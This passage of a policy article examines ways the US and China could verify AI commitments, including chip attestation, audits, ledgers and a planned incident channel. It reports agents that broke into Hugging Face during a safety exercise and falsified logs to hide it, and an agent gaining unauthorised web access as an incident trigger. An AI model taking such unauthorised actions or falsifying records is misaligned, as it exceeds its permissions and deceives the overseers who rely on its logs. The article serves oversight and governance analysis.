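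| New chips with built-in verification | Potentially any property both sides agree to check | Experts disagree about whether it is feasible |
| A neutral data centre | The result of checks carried out there | Both sides have to build and guard it together |

With the first method, China could test an American model for dangerous abilities. The developer would load the model into a protected part of the chip, China would load its test questions, and both would receive only the score, not each other's files. China would have to trust that the chip had no backdoor. That would be hard, because its regulator has accused NVIDIA of building them. The brief suggests that several countries jointly audit the hardware and software.

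Meters would reveal less, and buyers might accept them more readily. They could still expose a government that declared a busy cluster idle. The neutral data centre resembles the trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme, where inspectors re-run samples of training. If the two governments were hostile, the difficult part would be guarding the building for years so that neither could gain access alone.

The brief divides the work of checking developers into audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, attestations from hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. Combining them makes sense because if each method had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all four together would have a 94% chance. But the methods can fail together. At a secret data centre, nobody would carry out an audit and no software or hardware would report to the inspectors, so they would have to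 rely on whistleblowers. Adding more checks at declared sites doesn't help find undeclared ones, which is why the MIRI draft relies so heavily on intelligence gathering.

The scientists also describe a system of advance notice, in which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before a large training run. The company supplying the computing would check for this notice and refuse access without it, much as Chrome rejects web certificates that haven't been publicly logged. This could work well within a country that enforces it, but it would give a rival country much less assurance, because a government that wanted a secret run could order its cloud companies to allow it. Developers that own their data centres also have no outside supplier to refuse them.

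The scientists expect that sophisticated in-chip controls would take a few years to develop and spread to enough of the world's chips. For controls that rival states could rely on, expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The scientists therefore suggest starting with developers' own reports, cryptographic audit trails, or both. A ledger would fit that early stage, since software for it already exists. But between states, the early records would also be the least reliable, because people would write most of the entries and there would be little to check them against.

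### The Washington summit

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments published separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American account calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese account calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, and Beijing said it would take place in November.

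InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. California already requires developers to report serious incidents, but to a state office. The federal government would need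 a way to receive those reports, or a reporting requirement of its own, before it could pass them on to Beijing within hours.

A recent case shows why the two governments might care how companies keep their logs. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If a company sent a hash of its logs to an outside ledger every minute, an agent could not alter older entries without leaving evidence, though it could still write false entries once it gained control. Even this limited protection could be worth having for a government that has just received a report of an attack from a rival, because the government could check that nobody had rewritten the earlier entries to shift the blame.

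The channel would need only a few entries a year, and two governments can exchange and sign those without a shared ledger. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives a period of tension will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. That would be a reason to keep the records short and not copy them to any other country.

Neither government's published description of the dialogue mentions training runs. As a small first step, each side could tell the other when one of its companies was about to start a run above 10^26 FLOP, much as American developers would have had to tell the Commerce Department under the 2024 proposal. But these notices would show each side how fast its competitor was moving, and Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September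 summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.
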